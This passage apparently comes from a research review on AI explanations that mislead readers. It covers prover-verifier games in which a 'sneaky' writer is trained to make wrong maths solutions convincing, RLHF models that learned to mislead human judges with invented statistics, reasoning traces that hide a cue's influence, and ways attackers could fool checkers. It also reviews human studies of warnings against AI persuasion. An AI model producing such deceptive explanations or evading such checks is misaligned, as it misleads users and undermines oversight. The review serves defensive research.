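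In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied adversarial training to grade-school maths problems. The model writes out its working before its answer, and the working serves as the explanation. A much smaller language model, the checker, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. A helpful writer earns rewards for correct solutions that the checker accepts, while a deceptive writer, which the researchers call "sneaky", earns them for wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

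The game aims at two properties. Let *v(x, z)* be the checker's score, from 0 to 1, for solution *z* to problem *x*.

- Completeness: the helpful writer's solution is always correct, and the checker gives it a 1.
- Soundness: the checker gives a 0 to every wrong solution that a writer of the same kind could produce.

Nobody can test every wrong solution, so the researchers looked for a checker that accepts most good solutions and is hard to fool.

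### One round of the game

1. The researchers train the checker from its original weights. They show it right and wrong solutions to the same problem and train it to score the right ones higher. The solutions come from the starting model and, after the first round, from the writers of all earlier rounds.
2. They train the writers on a separate set of problems. One language model plays both roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. It writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares the final answers with the known one.
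3. They reward each solution according to its role, its correctness and the checker's score.
4. They stop when the deceptive writer's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful writer's right ones. These solutions then go into the checker's training data for the next round.

The reward that worked best is

*R = ±(V − V̄)* if *V > V̄*, and *R = −1* otherwise.

*V* is the checker's raw score, and *V̄* is the average score of the solutions the model wrote for the same problem in the same role. The sign is positive if the solution suits the role and negative otherwise. The example below shows the rewards for made-up scores that average 2.0.

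| Checker's score | Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Right | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | Right | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.0 | Wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, a writer can earn a higher reward for a convincing wrong solution than for a right one that the checker doubts. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness first. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the deceptive writer did not become steadily less successful. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the checker could sort solutions by style without learning to find mistakes. With the convincingness-first reward, a tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but was close to guessing by the last.

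The deceptive writer's mistakes became more subtle over the rounds. One solution from the third round calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet of rooms when a gallon covers 400. It adds up the areas correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step follows correctly from the mistake.

The checker also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new deceptive writers against it and counted the training steps they needed to fool it. When the checker's initial training had used a hundredth of the writer's computing power, no attack after the opening round succeeded within 8,000 steps. Attacks on a checker with a thousandth of the writer's computing power kept succeeding until round four. An even smaller checker made the training unstable, and one as large as the writer did not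 become more robust.

### How well people could judge the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people whose results looked like guessing. For comparison, they included solutions from the starting model and from a model trained only to get the answer right.

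The model trained only for correctness solved the most problems, but its text grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. People judged the helpful writer's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful writer solved substantially more problems.

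The game therefore prevented the loss of clarity that training for correctness alone would have caused, but it did not make solutions easier to judge than they were before training.

The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker and less encouraging. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions at first, but fewer as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed, because people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. Fatigue could explain the fall, but learning could not, since it would have raised their accuracy. If the result is real, the deceptive writer's wrong solutions became harder for people to catch even as the checker got better at catching them.

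This is a problem for the defence because readers need protection from bad explanations at least as much as they need clear good ones, and only the small model clearly gained that protection. Grade-school maths is also an easy starting point, since participants in Fan and colleagues' experiment already resisted wrong answers much better in maths than in medicine.

### The cost in correct answers

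The helpful writer's accuracy improved about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the helpful writer and 80% for the other model. A hospital would be unlikely to accept twice as many wrong recommendations in return for explanations that are easier to check.

Kim and Lee largely avoid this drawback by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only to get the answer right. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's working so that a checker can follow it, and is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. A deceptive translator generates arguments for wrong answers, and the checker is trained on the output of both translators.

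The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same kind of model reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that their version of the ordinary game did not let the writer reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the game's low score. They used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

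A translation counts as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than correctly describing how the solver reached it. The translator may replace a lucky guess with a tidy proof, which helps a reader check the answer but hides the guess. The translator also has to write something when the solver is wrong, and in the theoretical version of the game, the honest translator then gets a higher reward for a more convincing case, just like the deceptive one. The experiment's reward is meant to offset this by penalising unusually convincing translations of wrong answers, which is possible only because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

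### What happens when the judge does not improve

Many developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train a language model to score well with the reward model. If people tend to rate confident arguments highly, the language model can score higher by arguing confidently, whether or not its answers are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

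| Task and training signal | People's judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, imitation of general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after the training, but hardly more of the outputs were correct. On the reading task, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers after the training, which is worse than if they had tossed a coin. The comparison in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

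Before training, the model's explanations often defended one option and then switched to the other, which exposed the error. After training, they argued consistently, used invented statistics that sounded authoritative and picked out passages that favoured the wrong option. The model's wrong programs passed the few tests that people wrote for them and were harder to read. Nobody had told the model to deceive, so these texts are not manipulated explanations in the strict sense. But a provider who wants sound explanations could unintentionally train an explainer that writes much like one built by an attacker.

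The reward model in these experiments never changed, so a weakness the language model found early continued to produce high rewards. In the prover-verifier game, an output that exploits such a weakness becomes a training example for the next checker. A second advantage is that the game's rewards depend on whether the answer is correct as well as whether the checker approves.

It is not obvious which of these matters more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of approval, the models misled people far less often. Kirchner and colleagues tried a game without roles, in which the writer was rewarded only for convincing a checker that they kept retraining. The checker became somewhat more robust, but in the flawed pilot people were no better at judging the solutions. Both results suggest that improving the checker may not be enough if the writer is never rewarded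 for being right.

Rewarding only correctness also causes a problem, since it led to the unintelligible maths solutions. The two findings are compatible because a text that people cannot follow leads them to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, and Kirchner and colleagues counted both kinds of error.

### Training explanations to predict what the model does

A solution can be easy to check and still misrepresent how the model found it. Researchers who want faithful explanations often train for a measurable goal, that a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they do not, its explanation gave a false picture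 of how it answers, even though dolphins do swim.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this test into a reward for reasoning traces. In their main experiments, they add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. Training then works like this:

1. The model answers the question with the cue, producing a trace *r* and an answer *y*. It also answers the question without the cue, giving *y′*.
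2. Another language model, the simulator *g*, reads the original question *x*, the trace and the answer. It predicts the answer to the changed question *x′*.
3. The trace counts as faithful if *g(x, r, y, x′) = y′*.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state whether the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts.
5. The researchers train the model towards the faithful traces and away from the others.

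In one example, the training made the model's deference to the user visible without reducing it. The user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it was not. The model's answer matches hers both before and after training. Before training, the trace contains only reasons for that answer. After training, it contains an argument that eating the doughnut was wrong, followed by a statement that the model will follow the user's opinion.

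On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The model's accuracy in answering the questions usually fell by one or two points.

The improvement was limited in scope. Hase and Potts measure it with a score that combines the share of influenced answers the simulator detects with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. This score rose from 34% to 72% in one model for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. When the researchers changed the questions in more general ways, such as asking for the least where the original asked for the most, training improved predictions by about two points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from more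 predictable answers rather than better traces. Training on cues did not carry over to general changes, or vice versa.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting cues. In one conversation, a model explained a program containing a function called with the numbers 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said the function returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an automated investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

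The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models on them in two ways. Models trained to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour became better at it, even on conversations from a new source and on planted hints. Training models to write out the reasons for their behaviour produced weaker and mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that even without special training, models' explanations helped observers predict the models' answers across seven subject areas.

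In the ibuprofen case, a pharmacist could use the yes-or-no version to ask the tool whether it would still recommend the drug if the patient did not have kidney disease. A truthful yes would suggest that the tool had ignored the disease. But she would need to think of the question, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could make the change and see the result instead of asking.

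None of this training is likely to expose an adversarial explanation attack, because the attack leaves the answer unchanged. If an attacker adds an instruction to cite clinical trials and the tool would have recommended ibuprofen anyway, removing the instruction does not change the recommendation. The simulator can predict this from a trace that never mentions the instruction. The method of Hase and Potts also discourages the model from claiming an influence that did not affect its answer. To catch this attack, the training would have to reward traces that reveal what changed the explanation's wording.

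### Detectors trained on persuasive wrong explanations

The checker from a prover-verifier game can also filter explanations written by other models. Unlike most filters, it was trained on many wrong solutions designed to fool it. But a detector may learn something other than what its developers intended, as the checker did when it could rely on style.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to judge short mathematical proofs that came with explanations. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, supplied the correct labels. The 1,000 training examples included 480 failed proofs, 59 of which were deliberate near misses. The trained model classified every ordinary test example correctly. But when the researchers swapped the explanations so that they contradicted the proofs, it followed the explanation rather than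 the proof 99.5% of the time.

So this detector had learned to take its verdict from the explanation's wording. An attacker could fool it by attaching a confident explanation to a broken proof, which a detector of persuasive explanations should catch. Its perfect score on ordinary examples did not reveal the problem. Larger models may do better, but developers should test any such detector on explanations that disagree with the evidence.

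Other detectors look at a model's internal values instead of its text. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at identifying the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model. It did little better than guessing on the model that had learned through approval training to mislead people, so a provider could not assume that a detector tested on planted deception would recognise any other kind. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading internal values and asked it to predict how edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone.

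### What the training takes for granted

A prover-verifier game prepares a checker for the kind of deception used in its training. In the maths experiments, the deceptive writer could choose any wrong answer but had to show working that led to it, so there was always a faulty step to find. The attacker in the ibuprofen case starts from a fixed recommendation and can defend it using only true statements, by leaving out the patient's kidney disease. To catch this, a checker would have to compare the explanation with the patient's file and notice what is missing. Nobody has tested a prover-verifier game on omissions of this kind.

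The definition of soundness also covers only writers of the same kind as the helpful one, so it excludes attackers who use a stronger model or one trained on different data.

It is uncertain whether a model's robustness carries over to people, even for arithmetic. Judging a solution in 45 seconds also differs from reading a medical explanation while a patient waits. Kirchner and colleagues call for more extensive human studies and were surprised that training against a small model affected human readers at all.

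Correct labels are easy to get for school maths. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used labels from panels of three to five people who worked without a time limit. A hospital could pay specialists to do the same for prescriptions, although they would sometimes disagree. A bank has a harder problem, because it learns whether its borrowers repay but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on subjects with known answers will carry over to others, but they used only one dataset. Faithfulness training doesn't need correct labels, since it compares the explanation with the model's own behaviour.

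### When the attacker controls the prompt or the final text

In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a single model learned to write both helpful and deceptive solutions, and a passage in the prompt determined which role it played. If a company deployed this model, an attacker who could change only the prompt could switch it to the deceptive role, in which it was trained to make wrong solutions convincing. The company could reduce this danger by training the two roles as separate models and deploying only the helpful one, but nobody has tested whether a persuasive prompt would undo that model's training.

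Training the explainer does not protect against an attacker who rewrites its text afterwards, because the reader never sees what the explainer wrote. The attacker can use any model or write the text himself, so he need not resemble the deceptive writer from the game. He can also delete or replace a faithful reasoning trace.

A checker could still help in both cases, whoever wrote the explanation, if the hospital ran it on the text that appears on the doctor's screen and the attacker could not tamper with the checker or its verdict. The hospital would also have to limit how often outsiders could query the checker, because an attacker who gets a score for every attempt can train a writer against it, as the researchers did.

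## How a warning could protect a reader, and how to measure whether it does

A hospital that cannot check its tool's explanations can still put a notice above them. A general warning would tell doctors that AI systems can persuade or mislead people. An intent disclosure would tell them what this tool was instructed to persuade them of, and how. Neither notice changes the explanation itself, so a notice is useful only if it changes how doctors read the explanation. Psychologists have tested similar notices since the early 1960s, mostly with messages from human speakers and writers.

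### Why knowing about persuasion might help

One theoretical basis for warnings is the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright published in 1994 to describe how people cope with persuasion attempts. According to Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, its central idea is that people resist more when they recognise that someone intends to persuade them.

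In the ibuprofen case, a doctor might at first treat the cited trial as a good reason to prescribe the drug. Suppose she then learns from a notice that the tool is instructed to cite a favourable trial for every recommendation. The citation is now much weaker evidence, and she can discount it without finding an error in it, because she would probably have seen a favourable trial whether or not the drug suited this patient.

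Researchers distinguish warnings of intent, which tell people only that a message aims to persuade, from warnings of content, which give its topic and position. An intent disclosure includes both kinds of warning. A content warning lets people think of counter-arguments before the message arrives. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1977 by telling participants which position an upcoming message would take and having them write down their thoughts. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, report that the warned participants ended up further from the message's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

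A warning of intent gives people nothing specific to argue against in advance, but it can make them more critical once the message arrives. Another explanation, from reactance theory, is that people reject the message, whatever its topic, because they feel it threatens their freedom to hold their own view.

### What the forewarning experiments found

Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They report each effect as *d*, the difference between the average attitudes of warned and unwarned people, divided by the standard deviation. A negative *d* means warned people agreed less with the message.

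In 17 experiments that measured attitudes after the message, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (*d* = −0.38). If attitudes follow a normal distribution, about 65% of unwarned people agreed with the message more than the average warned person did. The effect depended heavily on the conditions.

| Condition | Effect of the warning (*d*) | Experiments |
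|---|---|---|
| Warning of intent only | −0.45 | 5 |
| Warning of topic and position only | −0.42 | 7 |
| Topic with important consequences for the participants | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic with few such consequences | −0.01 | 6 |
| Participants wrote down their thoughts before the message | −0.64 | 3 |
| An unrelated task distracted them before the message | +0.20 (not significant) | 3 |

Warnings that a message was intended to persuade worked about as well as warnings about its content, although reactance theory predicts that warnings of intent would produce more resistance. Wood and Quinn conclude that warnings work mainly by making people think critically about the message. The results for distraction and personal consequences support this, although some rest on only three experiments.

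These conditions may not hold for a busy doctor. If she sees the notice when she logs in and reads the explanation after three other patients, she will have been distracted in between. It is also unclear whether a prescription counts as a topic with personal consequences. The experiments used topics that affected the participants themselves, such as a new exam requirement at their own university, whereas a wrong prescription harms the patient rather than the doctor.

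Warnings did not remove the whole effect of a message. In seven experiments with a control group that received neither a warning nor a message, warned people still moved towards the message by 0.21 compared with that group.

The second meta-analysis covers 20 experiments that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. In these experiments, the warning had the opposite effect and moved people towards the position they expected to hear, by 0.37 on average and by 0.71 when they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift largely disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message. A study of warnings about explanations should therefore measure trust after people have read the explanation.

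All the messages in these meta-analyses opposed what the participants already believed, so the participants had an opinion to defend and probably some arguments for it. A person reading an explanation of a hard question may have neither, and a warning does not give them the knowledge they lack.

Wood and Quinn also found no significant link between a warning's effect and the strength of the message's arguments. Warned people may therefore resist good arguments as much as bad ones, though a comparison across so few experiments could easily miss a difference.

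### Practising on weakened examples

Inoculation prepares people more than a notice does. McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes its two parts: people realise that their view is open to attack, and they practise answering weak versions of the arguments against it.

More recent projects teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of particular arguments. One ran 90-second YouTube ads about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. The ads reached about 5.4 million users at roughly $0.05 per view, and people who watched them became better at identifying manipulative content. A hospital could similarly show doctors a convincing defence of a wrong prescription and then reveal what the defence left out. Komissarov proposes exercises with AI errors, but presents their benefit as a hypothesis.

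The general evidence for inoculation is encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. It also cites five studies with 7,286 participants, in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but helped them tell true content from false only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy.

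Recognising a tactic helps little if honest sources use it too. In the survey by Fan and colleagues, a participant trained to distrust citations would have had equal reason to doubt right and wrong answers. Training is also less useful when the manipulation is an omission, because the reader has less to recognise.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues caution that most inoculation research used static media, so its findings may not carry over to conversations with AI. This is less of a problem for a written explanation attached to a recommendation, which is more like a post or an article than a conversation.

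### Why warned people remain open to influence

A warning does little for a reader who thinks it applies only to others. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research on patients' attitudes to conflicts of interest, such as a doctor's ties to a drug company. Many people accept that these conflicts could affect doctors in general, but few can imagine them affecting their own doctor. A hospital doctor may likewise accept that AI explanations can be manipulated, but not imagine it happening with the tool she uses every day.

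People also underestimate how easily irrelevant information affects them. In one experiment that Cain describes, participants added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses correlated strongly with the phone numbers, an effect called anchoring. Yet most people say random numbers do not influence their judgement.

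Cain and Moore tested notices about deliberate anchoring. This bears on warnings about framing, because an anchor, like a persuasive framing, can change a judgement without adding evidence. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Each student also received one of four notices:

- somebody chose the figure to push the answer up;
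- somebody chose the figure to push the answer down;
- the figure is random;
- somebody may have been trying to influence the answer, in an unspecified direction.

The figures strongly affected the students' answers, but which notice they saw made no significant difference. Every student saw a notice, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning is better than none. It suggests that naming the direction of the manipulation adds little to a vague notice, but the evidence is weak because each of the eight combinations of figure and notice had only about 14 students.

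Repetition also weakens warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people become used to notices they see often, although changing a notice's appearance slows this. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings that interrupted a task but paid more attention to the same warnings at a quieter moment. A hospital that puts the same notice on every recommendation, just as the doctor is deciding, would run into both problems.

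### When disclosure makes the advice worse

A warning can also change what the adviser does. In the journal version of *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the person being advised worse off. Cain's dissertation gives the details of the experiment.

The researchers asked 147 students to play a game with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received written advice from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with the second kind of adviser, a line in large bold type under the advice disclosed this incentive.

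| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers inflated their advice further. Estimators discounted it more, but not enough to offset the extra inflation, and their errors grew. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly that. But individual guesses were further off than without disclosure, partly, it seems, because people differed in how much they discounted the advice. They could tell from the disclosure which way the advice was biased, but not by how much.

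The increase in errors is statistically significant, but the drop in earnings narrowly misses the usual threshold (*p* = 0.052). In a second experiment, 261 people estimated house prices under similar rules. Disclosure again raised the prices that advisers suggested, from about $236,000 to $255,000, and Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the inflated advice, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later tested. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and they may feel less obliged to hold back once that person has been warned. Both could affect the provider of an AI system. If the law required a notice, a provider could make its model argue more forcefully, and might feel that the notice had shifted responsibility to the doctor. An attacker who secretly rewrites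 explanations feels no obligation to hold back anyway, but could still make the text more persuasive to overcome the notice.

Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving advice to follow it. Patients may worry that refusing a doctor's recommendation after she discloses a conflict of interest will look like an accusation. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that this pressure falls when people can refuse unobserved. It is probably weaker, then, when a doctor working alone overrules software.

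Disclosure did reduce bias in some studies that Cain and Banker review, in which people received feedback on earlier advice, could punish bad advisers, or dealt with advisers who had been reminded of a professional duty to put clients first. But Cain and Banker object that these studies made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly dishonest. In medicine, biased advice is often defensible and the adviser may believe it.

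This objection applies well to the ibuprofen case, since the doctor may never learn that the tool selected its evidence. Competition is another possible safeguard. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that it may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But doctors whose hospital has installed only one tool cannot choose between competing tools.

### Counting right answers as well as wrong ones

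Discernment, which is how much more often people accept correct outputs than incorrect ones, is a better measure of whether a warning works than a fall in acceptance of wrong answers. A warning that lowers trust in everything could also cause that fall, but it would not protect readers. Orchinik and Rand likewise distinguish between making people more discerning and making them more sceptical in general, and they measured trust in AI separately from persuasion. But stable trust in AI would not prove that a warning is harmless, because people could trust AI as much as before and still reject more correct recommendations.

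Better discernment does not guarantee better decisions either. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 50%, and of right answers from 80% to 75%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, rises from 10 to 25 percentage points. But if 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, the warning prevents readers from accepting 2 of those 10 and causes them to reject 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so they make 2.5 fewer correct decisions.

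In general, let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the fall in acceptance of wrong answers and *b* the fall in acceptance of right ones. The change in correct decisions per 100 cases is

*100 × [aw − b(1 − w)]*,

and the warning breaks even when *w = b / (a + b)*. In the example this is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%.

| Answers that are wrong | Correct decisions gained per 100 | Correct decisions lost per 100 | Net change |
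|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.75 | −3.75 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 75% | 15.0 | 1.25 | +13.75 |

If a warning lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would leave discernment unchanged, and it would prevent as many mistakes as it caused only when half the answers were wrong.

The calculation assumes that rejecting a right answer leads to an error and rejecting a wrong one leads to a correct decision. This holds when the doctor must choose between two options. With more options, a doctor who rejects the right drug may still arrive at it on her own. If 60% of such doctors did, the loss at a 10% error rate would fall from 4.5 to 1.8 decisions, and the warning would help slightly. Similarly, if half of those who rejected a wrong drug chose another wrong one, the gain would fall from 2 decisions to 1.

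The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. At a 10% error rate, the example warning would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could well be true when accepting a wrong answer means a patient with kidney disease takes ibuprofen, and rejecting a right one means a delay in treating a sore knee.

### Testing a warning on explanations

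An experiment with a high share of wrong answers can make a warning look much better than it would be in practice. The example warning would look clearly beneficial at the error rates used by Fan and colleagues (75%) and Danry and colleagues (about 50%), but it would do harm in a hospital whose tool is right 90% of the time. Researchers should report separately how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, so a hospital can apply its own error rate.

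Researchers should also test ordinary and manipulated explanations of the same wrong answers. If a warning reduces how often people accept the answers by the same amount in both cases, it may have made them doubt the answers without protecting them specifically against manipulation. People also get used to notices, so a single session may overstate how well a warning works over months of daily use.

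The harm from a warning can be much harder to detect than its benefit. If each person makes one decision, researchers need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 50%. To detect a fall from 80% to 75% as reliably, they need about 1,090. With 200 people in each group, they would probably detect the benefit in the example but miss the loss of correct decisions that outweighs it.

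## Experiments with labels and warnings against AI persuasion

Since 2024, several research teams have shown notices to people who were about to read an AI's argument or talk to a persuasive chatbot. Some used an identity label, which states only that a text was written by an AI or that a conversation partner is one. Others used a general warning or an intent disclosure. Some notices had no measurable effect, and others roughly halved persuasion. A short lesson on AI made students ignore correct advice more often. Most of these experiments measured changes in political attitudes, and only a few tested whether people accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones.

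### Labelling the author as an AI

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). GPT-4o had written four messages, one each on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers had asked it to use evidence and expert endorsements, and they corrected its factual errors by hand. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

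Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed at most about 1.7 of the 9.7 points. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was.

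The test favoured the label in one respect, because the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views. But the label also called the AI an expert, which may have offset some of the distrust it would otherwise have caused. Older participants were a partial exception, since messages with the AI label moved them about three points less than messages with the human label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label identifying a chatbot as an AI in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and participants read that it came from a campaign for the policy. One group first saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat then repeated that they were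 talking to an AI.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

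### Disclosing what the chatbot was told to do

Another group in the same experiment saw the card with an added disclosure of the chatbot's intent. A highlighted box read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position it would defend. On the card, participants could also read quoted instructions to the chatbot, and that it would use facts, data and expert opinions and had been told to hide its purpose. The banner repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion.

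In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points. After adjusting for starting attitudes and other factors, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated a reduction of 6.8 points compared with no notice, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.2. This interval runs from about a third to three quarters of the control group's shift. The chatbot behaved identically in every group because its server never received information about which notice a participant had seen.

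The disclosure seems to have made people read more critically. Compared with people who saw only the identity label, those who saw the disclosure reported more counter-arguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 against 3.0 on average, so they were not cutting the conversation short. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after measuring attitudes, so they cannot show that critical reading caused the smaller shift.

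This result is relevant to explanations because the chatbot was instructed to cite specific studies, build a logical case and avoid emotional appeals. A competent attacker would write a manipulated explanation in much the same calm, expert style.

About half of the shift remained even though participants could read what the chatbot had been told to do. Some of the remaining shift may be reasonable, since the chatbot also gave participants facts they had not known. The experiment used policies on which an earlier study had found strong persuasion, and participants had to keep the card open and complete at least two rounds. A notice could have less effect when people can click it away.

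### Warning people about AI in general

People can give a general warning without knowing what a particular AI system has been told. Orchinik and Rand wrote one that goes well beyond the usual reminder that AI can make mistakes. They explained that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. They tested the warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total.

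In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome, scored from 0 to 100, combined four attitude questions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9).

In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political topics. The general warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who also learned which side the model would argue for, the reduction was 3.5 points, hardly different from the general warning alone (*p* = 0.86).

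Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand report that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. The uncertainty is probably greater than this interval indicates. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the control groups' average shift of 8.4 points. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the shifts without a warning varied so much that their average could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3 points.

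The true percentage could also be higher. The models nearly always argued against a person's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between. Some of the 8.4 points therefore probably did not come from persuasion, so the warning could not have prevented them. The experiments provide good evidence that the general warning reduced persuasion, but weaker evidence that it halved it. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

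### When the chatbot is right

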